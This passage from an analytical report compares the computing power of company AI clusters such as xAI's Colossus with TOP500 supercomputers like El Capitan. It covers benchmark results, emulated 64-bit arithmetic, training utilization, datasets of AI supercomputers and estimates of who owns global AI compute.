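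These results treat Colossus as one machine. Lockwood reports that xAI split the chips among four halls of 25,000 each and mentions rumors that the halls were not designed to run as a single system. One hall would have had a peak of 24.7 exaflop/s at 16-bit and 1.7 exaflop/s at 64-bit, about the same as one of Meta's clusters. It would have been faster than Frontier at 16-bit but slower than El Capitan at both precisions. If the halls are counted separately, the date when a company cluster passed the list's leader in 64-bit speed would be unknown.

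A slow connection between halls would matter less for training than for HPL. Google's job joined 199 pods of 256 chips. The links within the pods had a combined bandwidth of 73,400 terabits per second, 58 times the 1,270 between pods. Each pod held a complete copy of the model, so the pods only had to exchange their updates to the weights. HPL can't be divided as easily, because every processor works on the same system of equations.

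Colossus soon doubled in size. Pilz and colleagues put it at 200,000 chips in March 2025, probably 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory and the same rated speed. Its peak was then about 200 exaflop/s in 16-bit arithmetic and about 13.4 in 64-bit. *GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) accordingly gave El Capitan less than a quarter of Colossus's performance in May 2025. The calculation above gives 22% in 16-bit arithmetic but would give about 41% in 64-bit.

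### AI chips that give up 64-bit speed

Colossus passed El Capitan in 64-bit arithmetic only because its H100 chips, which NVIDIA also sold to scientific laboratories, are fast at it. According to NVIDIA's white paper, the H100 is three times as fast as the A100 in both 16-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. Over the next two generations, 16-bit speed rose and 64-bit speed fell.

The ratings in the table come from NVIDIA's specifications for its eight-chip systems and, for the H100, from its datasheet. All 16-bit speeds exclude sparsity.

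| Chip | 64-bit, teraflop/s | 16-bit, teraflop/s | 16-bit relative to 64-bit | 64-bit peak of 100,000 chips, exaflop/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 67 | 989 | 15 | 6.7 |
| B200 | 37 | 2,250 | 61 | 3.7 |
| B300 | 1.25 | 2,250 | 1,800 | 0.125 |
| Rubin | 33 | 4,000 | 121 | 3.3 |

The B300 has a thirtieth of the B200's 64-bit speed and the same 16-bit speed. In return, it is 50% faster in 4-bit arithmetic, which companies use mainly to run finished models. Lockwood describes the chip as having "essentially no FP64 performance" (FP64 is 64-bit arithmetic) and as clearly optimized for inference, which means running models. The version Nvidia sells in racks of 72 is slightly faster. Nvidia lists 100 teraflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic for the whole rack, or 1.4 per chip. At that rate, 2,400 B300s have the same 64-bit peak as about 50 H100s.

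A Colossus built today with 100,000 B300s would have a 64-bit peak of 125 to 139 petaflop/s. El Capitan's latest HPL score, 1,809 petaflop/s, is at least 13 times as high, and no tuning could close that gap. In 16-bit arithmetic, the same cluster would reach 225 to 250 exaflop/s, more than five times El Capitan's peak. At the B200's 1.8 kilowatts per installed chip, it would need around 180 megawatts. It would be much larger than El Capitan and far better for training AI, but it would not come near the top ten on the TOP500.

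Matching El Capitan's HPL score would take at least 1.3 million B300s, even if they ran at 100% of peak. They would need about 2,300 megawatts, nearly twice the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest known AI data center. Colossus 2 would therefore score lower than El Capitan on HPL even if it were full of B300s.

Google's and Amazon's chips are even less suited to HPL, which requires 64-bit arithmetic. Google rates the TPU v5e only for 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, and Amazon rates its Trainium chips only up to 32-bit. Since HPL's rules forbid emulating 64-bit arithmetic, a cluster built from these chips can't be meaningfully ranked on the TOP500, however fast it is at training.

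The trend may be reversing, at least at Nvidia. Its newest generation, Rubin, is rated at 33 teraflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic, far more than the B300 but only half as much as the H100. Nvidia also advertises 200 teraflop/s for 64-bit matrix multiplication by emulation. A cluster of 100,000 Rubin chips would have a native 64-bit peak of 3.3 exaflop/s, more than the 2.736 exaflop/s that TOP500 (2026) gives for LineShine. Its emulated peak would be 20 exaflop/s, but that speed would not count on the list.

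A company can therefore spend more, draw more power and train larger models but still fall behind in 64-bit speed. Its leads in 16-bit speed and power are not at risk in this way, because almost any AI chip it adds increases both.

### Testing the method

The chip count is the input most likely to be wrong, because companies announce plans as readily as finished machines, and a dataset that counts announcements can include clusters that are never built. Meta's post about its two clusters also mentions 350,000 H100s, but that was its target for the company's whole fleet by the end of 2024. Microsoft planned a cluster of 23,040 Blackwell chips in Loughton, England, for early 2027. Lockwood reports that Microsoft canceled the project in October 2026, after its partner Nscale failed to secure power for the site before 2030.

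When a company says a cluster is running, some of its chips may not be. Musk said in September 2024 that Colossus was already training a model. According to Nvidia, training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, which suggests that xAI started with only part of the hardware. The site had only 8 megawatts of power in July, enough for at most 11,000 H100s.

Colossus needed about 15,000 H100s to exceed Frontier's 16-bit peak and about 44,000 to exceed El Capitan's. It needed no more than 50,000 to exceed El Capitan's maximum power, and 82,000 to exceed its 64-bit peak. If a quarter of the announced chips had been idle or missing, Colossus would still have led in 16-bit speed and power but not in 64-bit speed. The 64-bit lead became much safer by March 2025, when the cluster had 200,000 chips.

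The power estimates can be checked against El Capitan, whose power draw was measured. AMD rates the MI300A at 550 watts normally and 760 at its peak. For the 43,808 chips in El Capitan's first HPL run, that gives 24 to 33 megawatts, and the measured figure of 29.6 is near the middle. The method may be less accurate for H100 clusters, because the MI300A includes its own CPU and so needs less supporting hardware than an H100. Still, an error of 20 or 30% would not change the result for Colossus.

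Peak speed does worse in the same kind of test. With matrix units, the 45,000 chips in El Capitan's latest HPL run have a 64-bit peak of 5.5 exaflop/s, twice LineShine's 2.7, but LineShine is 22% faster on HPL. Calculating from chip counts would therefore put the top two machines on the TOP500 in the wrong order. A lead of a quarter in 64-bit peak, like that of Colossus over El Capitan, is weak evidence of which machine would win on HPL. A fivefold lead in 16-bit peak is much stronger evidence of a real difference in speed.

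Part of the difference between peak and useful speed comes from the network, which the calculation ignores. In *Meta's H100 clusters*, Lockwood describes each cluster as eight pods of 3,072 chips, with full bandwidth inside a pod and only a seventh as much between pods. Meta wrote that communication in its large clusters was at first "poor and inconsistent", using anywhere from 10% to 90% of the possible bandwidth. Meta then changed how it assigned jobs and routed data, which raised the figure above 90% without changing the number of chips or the calculated peak.

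Google's training job gives an idea of how much of their peak speed chips reach at full scale. The best result on a single pod of 256 chips was a model FLOP utilization of 67%, meaning that two-thirds of the chips' 16-bit peak went into arithmetic the training strictly needed. On all 50,944 chips, Google observed 5.32 exa-operations per second with 8-bit integers, about 27% of the 8-bit peak.

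## Benchmark runs and training logs: what has been measured

Microsoft's Eagle has the highest HPL score of any AI cluster that a company has submitted to the TOP500. According to TOP500, it solved 11,796,480 equations at 561.2 petaflop/s. That takes 1.09 × 10^21 operations, so the run lasted 1,950 seconds, or 32 and a half minutes, and Lockwood gives the same time. The coefficients filled nearly all the memory on Eagle's 14,400 H100s, which favors a high score. The speed per chip was

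561.2 petaflop/s ÷ 14,400 = 39 teraflop/s

or 58% of the H100's rated 67 teraflop/s.

Microsoft ran HPL once, on part of a larger cluster. TOP500's *Microsoft Azure* page shows Eagle as the company's only system on all seven lists from November 2023 to November 2026. Aurora and JUPITER also entered the list with scores from partly installed machines (585 and 793 petaflop/s), but their laboratories later reran HPL on more of the hardware. In *ISC'25 recap* (2025), Lockwood, who worked on Microsoft's supercomputers at the time, explains that a cluster like Eagle typically starts training once its first large batch of chips is running, and the training job then expands onto each new batch.

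Other machines with chips of the H100's generation reached similar speeds per chip. The table's entry for Nebius, a cloud company, is based on an assumed eight chips per server. JUPITER's November score comes from Lockwood's *SC'25 recap* (2025).

| HPL run | Chips | Score, petaflop/s | Teraflop/s per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius, 2023 | 1,520 H100 | 46 | 30 |
| Nvidia's Eos, 2023 | 3,328 H100 | 121.4 | 36 |
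| Nebius's ISEG2, June 2025 | 4,992 H200 | 202 | 40 |
| Eagle, 2023 | 14,400 H100 | 561.2 | 39 |
| JUPITER, June 2025 | about 18,600 GH200 | 793 | 43 |
| JUPITER, November 2025 | 23,536 GH200 | 1,000.2 | 42 |

The larger machines performed at least as well per chip as the smaller ones, and JUPITER's rate barely changed when the run grew by a quarter. One reason is that a larger machine has enough memory to run a larger problem.

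### What untested clusters would score

At Eagle's rate, 100,000 H100s would score 3.9 exaflop/s, close to the 3.8 that Lockwood estimates for Colossus. The lowest and highest rates in the table give 3.0 and 4.3. Any of these scores would have put Colossus well ahead of El Capitan's 1.742 exaflop/s in November 2024 and would beat LineShine's 2.198 today. Colossus would have fallen behind El Capitan only if its rate had been below 17 teraflop/s per chip, less than half of Eagle's.

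This is better evidence than comparing peak 64-bit performance, where Colossus led El Capitan by only about a quarter. H100s reach a larger share of their peak on HPL than El Capitan's chips do, so Colossus's estimated HPL score is more than twice El Capitan's.

The same calculation gives 0.96 exaflop/s for each of Meta's two clusters of 24,576 H100s. Frontier had already scored 1.10 exaflop/s at its debut in 2022, so neither cluster would have led the TOP500 in March 2024.

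After Colossus doubled in size, its 200,000 chips would have scored about 7.8 exaflop/s, or 40% of the combined 19.57 exaflop/s that the Russian publisher Открытые системы gives for all 500 machines on the November 2026 list. It would take about 500,000 H100s to match that total.

These estimates apply only to chips of the H100's generation. SoftBank's CHIE-4 scored 33 teraflop/s per chip with the newer B200, so a company that replaced its H100s with the same number of B200s would lower its HPL score. B300s would lower it much further because they have almost no 64-bit hardware.

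A single HPL score also requires one network across all the chips, unlike the comparison with the whole list, whose total comes from 500 separate machines. Lockwood describes Colossus's network as 400-gigabit Ethernet with three layers of switches, whereas Eagle uses InfiniBand. More importantly, if the rumors are right, Colossus's four halls were not designed to run as one system. One hall of 25,000 H100s would have scored about 0.97 exaflop/s, which in November 2024 would have placed it fourth, behind El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora, instead of first.

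A system can score well on HPL even if its network is not equally fast everywhere. In *ISC'26 recap* (2026), Lockwood infers from a diagram and other details that bandwidth in LineShine's network falls by a factor of about 7.7 between the lowest and highest layers, yet LineShine reaches 80% of its peak on HPL. Meta's clusters were similar, with a seventh as much bandwidth between pods as inside them. A slow link between Colossus's halls would therefore not necessarily lead to a poor score, although LineShine has an advantage because its CPUs don't have to copy data to and from separate accelerators. Without a suitable link, each hall would need its own HPL run.

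The chips must also keep working for the whole run. JUPITER passed one exaflop/s by using all 5,884 of its nodes for two hours and seven minutes. Lockwood thinks ordinary applications are unlikely to repeat this, because a large machine almost always has some failed nodes. An HPL run on 100,000 H100s would take about 86 minutes if the problem again filled the memory, and it would use 12,500 servers, more than twice JUPITER's node count. The operator could leave out some servers, and a run on 90% of the chips would still score about 3.5 exaflop/s.

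### HPL-MxP results

HPL-MxP comes closer than HPL to measuring what AI chips are designed for. The program uses low-precision arithmetic to eliminate the unknowns in a set of equations, which gives a rough solution. It then checks how far that solution is from satisfying the original equations and calculates a correction. According to *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (2025), repeating these two steps restores the 64-bit accuracy expected of HPL.

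The elimination takes about 2/3·*n*³ operations, as in HPL, but each round of refinement takes only a multiple of *n*². With millions of equations, nearly all the time goes into the low-precision elimination. The score is still the standard HPL operation count divided by the running time, so it is the speed a conventional 64-bit machine would need to finish in the same time.

TOP500 gives these results for June 2026, and the top three were the same in November:

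| Machine | HPL-MxP, exaflop/s | Multiple of HPL score |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 16.7 | 9.2 |
| Aurora | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| Frontier | 11.4 | 8.4 |
| LineShine | 7.92 | 3.6 |

LineShine gains least because its processors are only four times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in 64-bit.

The results also show that 16-bit peaks can be misleading. El Capitan's 16-bit peak is three times Frontier's, but its HPL-MxP score is only 1.5 times as high. Frontier scored nearly 80% of its 16-bit peak and LineShine about 72%, but El Capitan scored only 38%.

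Eagle, Meta's two clusters and Colossus are missing from the top of this ranking. In TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe’s First Exascale System* (2025), the highest-ranked company AI machine is CHIE-4, in fifth place with 3.3 exaflop/s. Lockwood observed in June 2025 that everyone submitting HPL-MxP scores was also submitting HPL scores. Companies that stay off the main list therefore tend to stay off this one too, even though their chips would do much better on it.

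Colossus would have needed 17% of its 16-bit peak to match El Capitan's score. One of Meta's clusters would have needed 69% of its peak to match El Capitan and 47% to match Frontier's latest score. If Meta's H100s had been only as efficient as El Capitan's chips, that cluster would have scored below Frontier, even though its peak was two-thirds higher. Based on the peaks, there is little doubt that Colossus was faster than El Capitan, but it is unclear whether Meta's clusters were faster than Frontier in practice.

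CHIE-4's result works out to about 810 teraflop/s per B200. Roughly 21,000 B200s would match El Capitan, the leader, if that rate held in a system of that size. The chip count could be twice as high if SoftBank used 8-bit arithmetic, because the B200's 8-bit units are twice as fast as its 16-bit ones.

The precision matters because the benchmark originally did not specify how to rank runs in different formats. The Japanese research institute AIST ran it in both 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, so its ABCI 3.0 machine held sixth and tenth place at the same time. The rules now require at least 16-bit floating-point numbers, as Lockwood reports in *HPL MxP*.

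He still considers the benchmark flawed. It uses systems of equations that are easy to solve in low precision, and it skips the row reordering that HPL requires. He thinks the score essentially measures the chips' low-precision matrix units. That is a serious defect in a benchmark for scientific computing, but it matters less for AI clusters, whose owners are mostly paying for the speed of those units. Skipping the row reordering also reduces communication between processors, however, which makes HPL-MxP a weaker test of the network.

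### The dispute over emulated 64-bit arithmetic

Chips with little 64-bit hardware can still produce 64-bit results by combining many low-precision calculations. The best-known method is the Ozaki scheme, which resembles long multiplication. Someone who can multiply only two-digit numbers can still multiply 1,234 by 5,678 by splitting each number into two parts:

(12 × 100 + 34) × (56 × 100 + 78)

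This takes four small multiplications: 12 × 56, 12 × 78, 34 × 56 and 34 × 78. Shifting the results to the right places and adding them gives exactly 7,006,652.

The Ozaki scheme does the same with whole matrices. It splits a matrix of 64-bit numbers into several matrices of short numbers, multiplies these in pairs on the chip's low-precision units and adds up the results in higher precision. A 64-bit number has 53 significant bits, which fit into eight pieces of seven bits each. Splitting two matrices this way gives 8 × 8 = 64 pairs of pieces. The program can skip the pairs that would affect only digits beyond 64-bit precision, which leaves 36.

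Emulation is therefore worthwhile only if the low-precision units are several dozen times as fast as the 64-bit ones. On the H100, 8-bit arithmetic is 30 times as fast, so emulation gains little or nothing. On Blackwell chips such as the B200, Lockwood puts the ratio at more than 100. Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues reported that emulation doubled the B200's speed on HPL to 68.4 teraflop/s, which is a large gain but smaller than that ratio suggests.

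The TOP500's ban on results obtained through emulation is at least consistent with its ban on methods like Strassen's, because emulation also performs a different number of operations than the HPL formula assumes.

Lockwood objects that an emulated run can produce the same answer with the same accuracy in less time. In his notes on an essay by the computer scientist Dan Reed, he argues that the ban has reduced HPL to measuring "outputs" (the speed of the 64-bit hardware) when it should measure "outcomes" (the solution of a system of equations).

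He calls the scheme itself perhaps over-hyped because it applies to only a narrow part of scientific computing. It speeds up the multiplication of dense matrices, which makes up nearly all of HPL but a much smaller part of many simulations. HPCG, another benchmark the TOP500 publishes, is limited mainly by how fast data arrives from memory. El Capitan scores 17.41 petaflop/s on it, less than 1% of its HPL score, and faster multiplication would barely raise that figure. Emulation could therefore double a machine's HPL score without making most simulations noticeably faster. But native 64-bit HPL scores have the same weakness, so this is more an argument against relying on HPL at all than for the ban.

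The better defense of the rule is that it keeps results comparable from year to year. The list has tracked 64-bit speed since 1993. If it began to accept emulated runs, speeds would jump suddenly, and readers could not tell how much of the jump came from new machines. Separate rankings for native and emulated runs would avoid this problem and address Lockwood's objection.

Changing the rule would mainly benefit machines with AI chips. At the emulated rate for a single B200, 100,000 of them would score about 6.8 exaflop/s, three times LineShine's score. LineShine would gain nothing from its 16-bit units, because they are only four times as fast and emulation would take at least 15 multiplications in place of one, even if each 64-bit number were split into only five pieces. Lockwood writes that LineShine has no 8-bit hardware, but Dongarra (2026) lists 8-bit integers among the formats it supports,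 without giving a speed for them.

Lockwood expects that if the TOP500 allowed emulation, its leading scores would jump to tens of exaflop/s. That decision may soon fall to SIGHPC, the supercomputing group of the professional society ACM, because the list's three longtime organizers, Jack Dongarra, Horst Simon and Erich Strohmaier, are handing the list over to it. They will stay on the steering committee.

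### Measurements from AI training

MLPerf Training is the standard industry benchmark for AI training. Participants train a specified model until it reaches a specified quality and report how long it took. In 2025 CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI, ran it with IBM and Nvidia on a system named Carina. They used 39 racks of Nvidia's GB200, which combines Blackwell GPUs with a CPU. The racks contained 624 nodes with four GPUs each, or 2,496 GPUs.

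Lockwood noticed that the three companies "did not appear to bother with HPL". At the B200's measured rate, Carina would have scored about 86 petaflop/s on HPL, which would have placed it somewhere between 21st and 85th on the June 2026 list. A company can therefore run a public benchmark on a machine that would easily qualify for the TOP500 and still not submit it to the list.

MLPerf results are a poor guide to the size of the largest clusters, because participants choose how many chips to use. Carina's run used about 1% as many chips as Colossus had by then. Nvidia's 2023 run on Eos was larger, with 10,752 H100s. At Eagle's HPL performance per H100, those chips would have scored about 420 petaflop/s, but Eos is on the TOP500 list at 121, so in this case MLPerf gave a much better idea of the machine's size than the TOP500 did.

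Developers' reports on their own training runs are more useful for comparing speeds. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token, or piece of a word. Two of these are for computing the model's prediction and four for working out how to change the parameters. Model FLOP utilization is then

utilization = (6 × parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip)

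Time that chips spend waiting for data, recovering from failures or repeating calculations to save memory lowers the result.

Meta reported in 2024 that it trained its largest Llama 3 model at about 40% utilization on 16,384 H100s. That is about 6.5 exaflop/s of useful 16-bit arithmetic. Sajal Dash and colleagues at Oak Ridge reported in 2023 reaching 32% of peak with a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 of Frontier's GPUs, about 4% of the machine's total. If all of Frontier had sustained that rate, it would have delivered about 4.6 exaflop/s.

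By this measure, Meta's job did about 40% more useful work per second than all of Frontier could have done, using only two-thirds as many H100s as one of Meta's clusters contained. This largely removes the doubt that the HPL-MxP results raise about Meta's lead in 16-bit speed. These figures don't show Frontier to be more efficient than an H100 cluster at training, though it may be at solving equations. Frontier would have needed 45% utilization to match Meta's job, and large jobs usually lose efficiency as they grow.

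Google's November 2023 job ran at 5.32 exa-operations per second, which was also slightly above the estimate for Frontier. But Google did part of that work with 8-bit integers, so the result is weaker evidence of a lead in 16-bit arithmetic.

A utilization of 40% is far higher than many scientific programs achieve. The program that won the 2025 Gordon Bell Prize, supercomputing's best-known award, produces tsunami warnings. Its fastest version reached 5.2% of theoretical peak on El Capitan's chips. Another version reached 5.5% but took longer to finish, so a higher share of peak does not always mean a faster result. Likewise, an AI developer can sometimes get a better model sooner with a method that uses the chips less fully.

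Colossus had 2.3 times El Capitan's 16-bit peak in late 2024, so it delivered more useful arithmetic unless its utilization was less than 44% of what El Capitan could achieve on the same kind of job. A gap that large is possible, given that Frontier's share of peak on HPL-MxP is twice El Capitan's and Google's single-pod tests reached a far higher share of peak than its full job. By March 2025, Colossus had 200,000 chips and could have delivered more useful arithmetic than El Capitan even with less than a quarter of El Capitan's utilization.

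Google's job on 50,944 TPUs is the largest of these company measurements, and Eagle's HPL run used fewer than a third as many chips. None of these measurements comes from a cluster of 100,000 chips or more. The speeds given here for Colossus are therefore extrapolated from much smaller systems, on the assumption that its network and software work about as well as theirs at several times the size.

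## Datasets built from public announcements: growth and ownership

A few well-documented clusters are enough to show that companies passed the leaders of the TOP500. Finding out how fast the two groups grew, and who owns most of the world's AI computing power, takes data on hundreds of systems. Pilz and colleagues collected such data for a study published in April 2025. Their dataset has 501 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, including government machines such as Frontier and El Capitan, whose accelerators can train AI models. It also has 225 older systems, including Summit.

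### How the researchers found 500 systems

The researchers automated most of the search. A program ran Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster" in consecutive 12-day windows, which turned up more than 20,000 web pages. GPT-4o, a language model, then extracted the names and chip counts of any systems on those pages. After removing duplicates, the researchers checked the remaining candidates, about 2,500, by hand. They also used MLPerf results, a database of well-known AI models, and the TOP500, whose core counts they used to work out chip counts. Two analysts searched for Chinese systems in Chinese.

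To qualify, a system needed AI chips on a single campus and, when it started running, at least 1% of the peak speed of the largest AI supercomputer at the time. By March 2025 that meant about 2,000 H100s.

The researchers had good reason to leave planned systems out of their calculations. Epoch AI's public copy of the dataset lists a plan for 45,000 Blackwell chips at the Loughton site as "likely", but Microsoft has since canceled its cluster there. But the plan listed for Colossus 2, 550,000 chips equal to 1.4 million H100s, was close to the 1.475 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI now attributes to the site.

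Only 15% of the power figures come from the owners. For the other systems, the researchers calculated peak demand:

power = number of chips × rated power per chip × 2.03 × facility overhead

The factor of 2.03 covers the rest of the servers and the network. The facility overhead, for cooling and power conversion, falls from 1.22 in 2019 to 1.10 in 2025. For Colossus in March 2025, this gives

200,000 × 0.7 kilowatts × 2.03 × 1.10 = 313 megawatts

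The study rounds this to 300, while the public dataset has 280. For the first 100,000 chips at Colossus, the dataset lists 143 megawatts calculated and 150 reported, so the formula works well there. Across the systems with both figures, the correlation between them was 0.97. That is weaker evidence of the formula's accuracy than it looks, because the correlation would be just as high if the formula gave twice the true power for every system.

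They estimated missing hardware costs in a similar way:

cost = number of chips × price per chip × 1.64 × 1.23 × 0.85

The three factors account for the servers, the network and an assumed bulk discount of 15%. The resulting estimate for Colossus is $7.1 billion. The researchers expect 90% of their cost estimates to be within a factor of about three of the true cost, so Colossus could have cost from a little over $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Even the low end is more than three times the $600 million they give for each of Frontier and El Capitan.

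### Growth rates

Pilz and colleagues estimated growth from the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest in 16-bit arithmetic when they started running. The table shows the factor by which each quantity grew per year between 2019 and March 2025, with 90% confidence intervals in parentheses.

| | All leading systems | Companies' leading systems |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit peak speed | 2.54 (2.35–2.74) | 2.69 (2.47–2.92) |
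| Number of chips | 1.60 (1.45–1.78) | 1.82 (1.66–2.00) |
| Speed per chip | 1.60 (1.49–1.71) | 1.50 (1.44–1.57) |
| Hardware cost | 1.92 (1.76–2.11) | 2.06 (1.88–2.26) |
| Power | 1.95 (1.77–2.15) | 2.16 (1.98–2.35) |
| Speed per watt | 1.34 (1.25–1.43) | 1.27 (1.23–1.31) |

Speed doubled every nine months, and cost and power doubled roughly every year. Adding chips and using faster ones contributed equally to the growth in speed, although companies relied more on adding chips.

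These rates describe the top ten as a group, and the record itself grew more slowly. In January 2019, Summit had the highest power demand of the leading systems, at 13 megawatts. Colossus needed 280 to 300 megawatts in March 2025, about 22 times as much, which is growth of about 65% a year. Doubling every year would have made it 72 times as much. Colossus's peak 16-bit speed was 57 times Summit's, which is growth of 93% a year, compared with 154% in the table.

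The difference arises because Summit was far ahead of most other systems in 2019. Pilz and colleagues found several machines from 2017 and 2018 that were well above the later trend, but they started their regressions in 2019 because their earlier data were too sparse. They acknowledge that including the older systems would probably lower the growth rate for chip numbers. It would likely lower the rates for speed and power too.

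The record also grew unevenly, rising sevenfold in the five years to June 2024, when one of Meta's clusters held it, and eightfold in the next nine months.

### Companies and governments

The 16-bit speed of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold (90% interval 1.6 to 2.2) for the leading government and university systems. If both groups had been growing at the same rate, a difference this large would have appeared by chance about 2% of the time.

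A modest difference in growth rates soon becomes a large gap. If both groups had started level, the ratio between them after *t* years would be

(2.7 ÷ 1.9)^*t* = 1.42^*t*

The ratio doubles every two years. From January 2019 to March 2025, it reaches 8.7. The actual ratio between Colossus and El Capitan, the largest known system in each group, was about 4.5.

The main reason for the smaller gap is that the largest public systems were ahead in 2019. A ratio that grows 8.7-fold to reach 4.5 must have started at about a half. OpenAI's 2020 cluster had 36% as many GPUs as Summit, which fits that estimate reasonably well.

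The ratio between two individual machines also depends heavily on the date. In September 2024, Colossus had 6.8 times the 16-bit peak performance of Frontier, then the leading public machine. The ratio fell to 2.3 when El Capitan took the public lead in November and rose to 4.5 when Colossus doubled in size. Estimates of the gap based on the growth rates are also imprecise. If company and public machines start level, the ratio reaches 2.2 with the lowest company rate and highest public rate in the confidence intervals, and 39 with the highest company rate and lowest public rate.

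Companies' share of the total capacity in the study's dataset rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to 15%. Joint projects made up the rest. The United States had about 75% of the total capacity in March 2025, and China had about 15%.

### What the missing systems could change

All these shares apply only to the dataset, which covers an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Pilz and colleagues arrived at that range by comparing their chip counts with public estimates of production and purchases. They had found 20 to 37% of Nvidia's H100s but less than 4% of Google's TPUs. Coverage also varied by company, from 43% of the H100s that Meta was thought to own to 5% of Google's and none of Apple's. They could match only about half of the 25 largest known training runs to a confirmed or plausible system.

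Companies that sell chips or rent them out have a reason to advertise large clusters. Google mostly uses its TPUs in its own data centers, so it has less to gain from publicity. Some entries for large systems are also little more than informed guesses. The dataset lists 100,000 H100s for OpenAI in Goodyear, Arizona, as many as Colossus had at its launch, but according to a note on the entry in Epoch AI's copy, nearly everything about it comes from inference and rumor.

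The missing systems don't undermine the finding that companies passed the public leaders. Another company cluster could only widen the lead or move its start earlier. Only an unlisted government machine more than four times as fast as El Capitan would overturn the finding for March 2025. The lead may well have started earlier, at least if whole sites are counted. Epoch AI now estimates that a Google site in Papillion had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, three weeks before Colossus. The study's dataset can't have included that site, because the dataset had only 95,000 TPUs in total, and three-quarters of them were an older model with a fraction of an H100's speed.

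Incomplete data is also unlikely to explain all of the rise in companies' share. In the dataset, companies' capacity rose from two-thirds that of public owners to more than five times as much, an eightfold increase in the ratio. Coverage of companies relative to public owners would have had to improve eightfold to produce that increase alone. Systems with more than 10,000 chips were rare in 2019, but by 2025 several companies had announced clusters of 100,000 or more.

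The shares themselves are much less certain. Governments publicize their machines more than companies do, so the dataset probably overstates the public share. If it included every public system, public owners would have 15% of the dataset but only 1.5 to 3% of the world's capacity. The 40% figure for companies in 2019 may be too low for the same reason, and companies could already have had a majority that year.

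Changes in coverage can also distort growth rates. Pilz and colleagues found that China's total 16-bit capacity grew 3.5-fold in their dataset in 2024, but only 1.7-fold in estimates from the market research firm IDC. The dataset's coverage of China doubled that year, from 10% to 20%. Similarly, China's share of world capacity in the dataset rose from 20% in 2019 to 40% in early 2022, then fell to 15%, and the researchers don't know whether the rise was real.

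Outsiders can't settle this from the public data because Pilz and colleagues removed the names and sources of Chinese systems and rounded their specifications to one significant figure. They also withheld how they found these systems, because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had been redacted or replaced with malware.

### Worldwide capacity and its owners

Epoch AI has since estimated the world's AI computing power from chip sales, a method that doesn't rely on companies announcing their clusters. Its *AI Chip Sales* covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which supply the large majority of AI computing capacity. The estimates draw on the chipmakers' financial reports, analysts' research and news coverage.

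In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put global AI compute at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the hardware needed over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City uses. Guancha's article on the November 2026 TOP500 list repeated the 15 million figure, which was badly out of date by then.

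Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier. El Capitan's 16-bit peak equals that of about 44,000 H100s, or 0.2% of the 2025 total. Because installation takes time, only about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation if chips enter use three months after sale, or about 12 million if the delay is six months.

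The total has kept growing quickly. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that more than 60 large sites, running or under construction in July 2026, had a combined capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power. That implies a worldwide total of about 44 million, though the true total could be lower because some of the 12 million may not have been running yet. If the total had continued to triple every year, it would have reached nearly 40 million by then.

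Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips by dividing the sales among buyers. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue, and Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending to split that half among them. The combined figure for the largest buyers is therefore more certain than the figure for any one of them.

By this method, the five largest American hyperscalers, or operators of very large data centers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Their share had been 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about a quarter of the total, or 5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5%.

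The remaining 24% or so includes cloud companies such as CoreWeave, AI developers such as SpaceXAI, governments and universities, so the public share must be well below a quarter. This supports Pilz and colleagues' finding that companies dominate, and it comes from largely separate evidence.

The two estimates for China are harder to compare because the study's 15% is for systems located in China, whereas the 5% is for chips that Chinese companies own. The 5% also leaves out smuggled chips, which may number in the hundreds of thousands, but probably not the millions needed to catch up with the American hyperscalers.

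Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, so almost all the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use is listed under other companies' names. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million). That is about 40 times El Capitan's capacity, though it is spread over many sites. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 to 51% of the chips then in operation.

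### The extrapolation to 2030

Pilz and colleagues also projected the size of the largest AI supercomputer in June 2030 if growth continued at the same rates from Colossus in March 2025. It would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power. Its 16-bit speed would be 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, equal to 20 million H100s, or about as much computing power as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

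Growth since the study can be set against the same trend lines. The trend columns in the table compound the March 2025 figures for Colossus at the study's annual rates. (The study's own table has rounder, lower numbers for June 2026: 500,000 H100-equivalents, 600 megawatts and $14 billion.)

| | Trend, June 2026 | New Carlisle, mid-2026 | Trend, December 2026 | Colossus 2, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
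| H100-equivalents | 640,000 | 700,000 | 1.0 million | 1.475 million |
| Power, gigawatts | 0.65–0.7 | 1.1 | 0.9–1.0 | 1.25 |
| Cost, billions of dollars | 16 | 35 | 22 | no figure |

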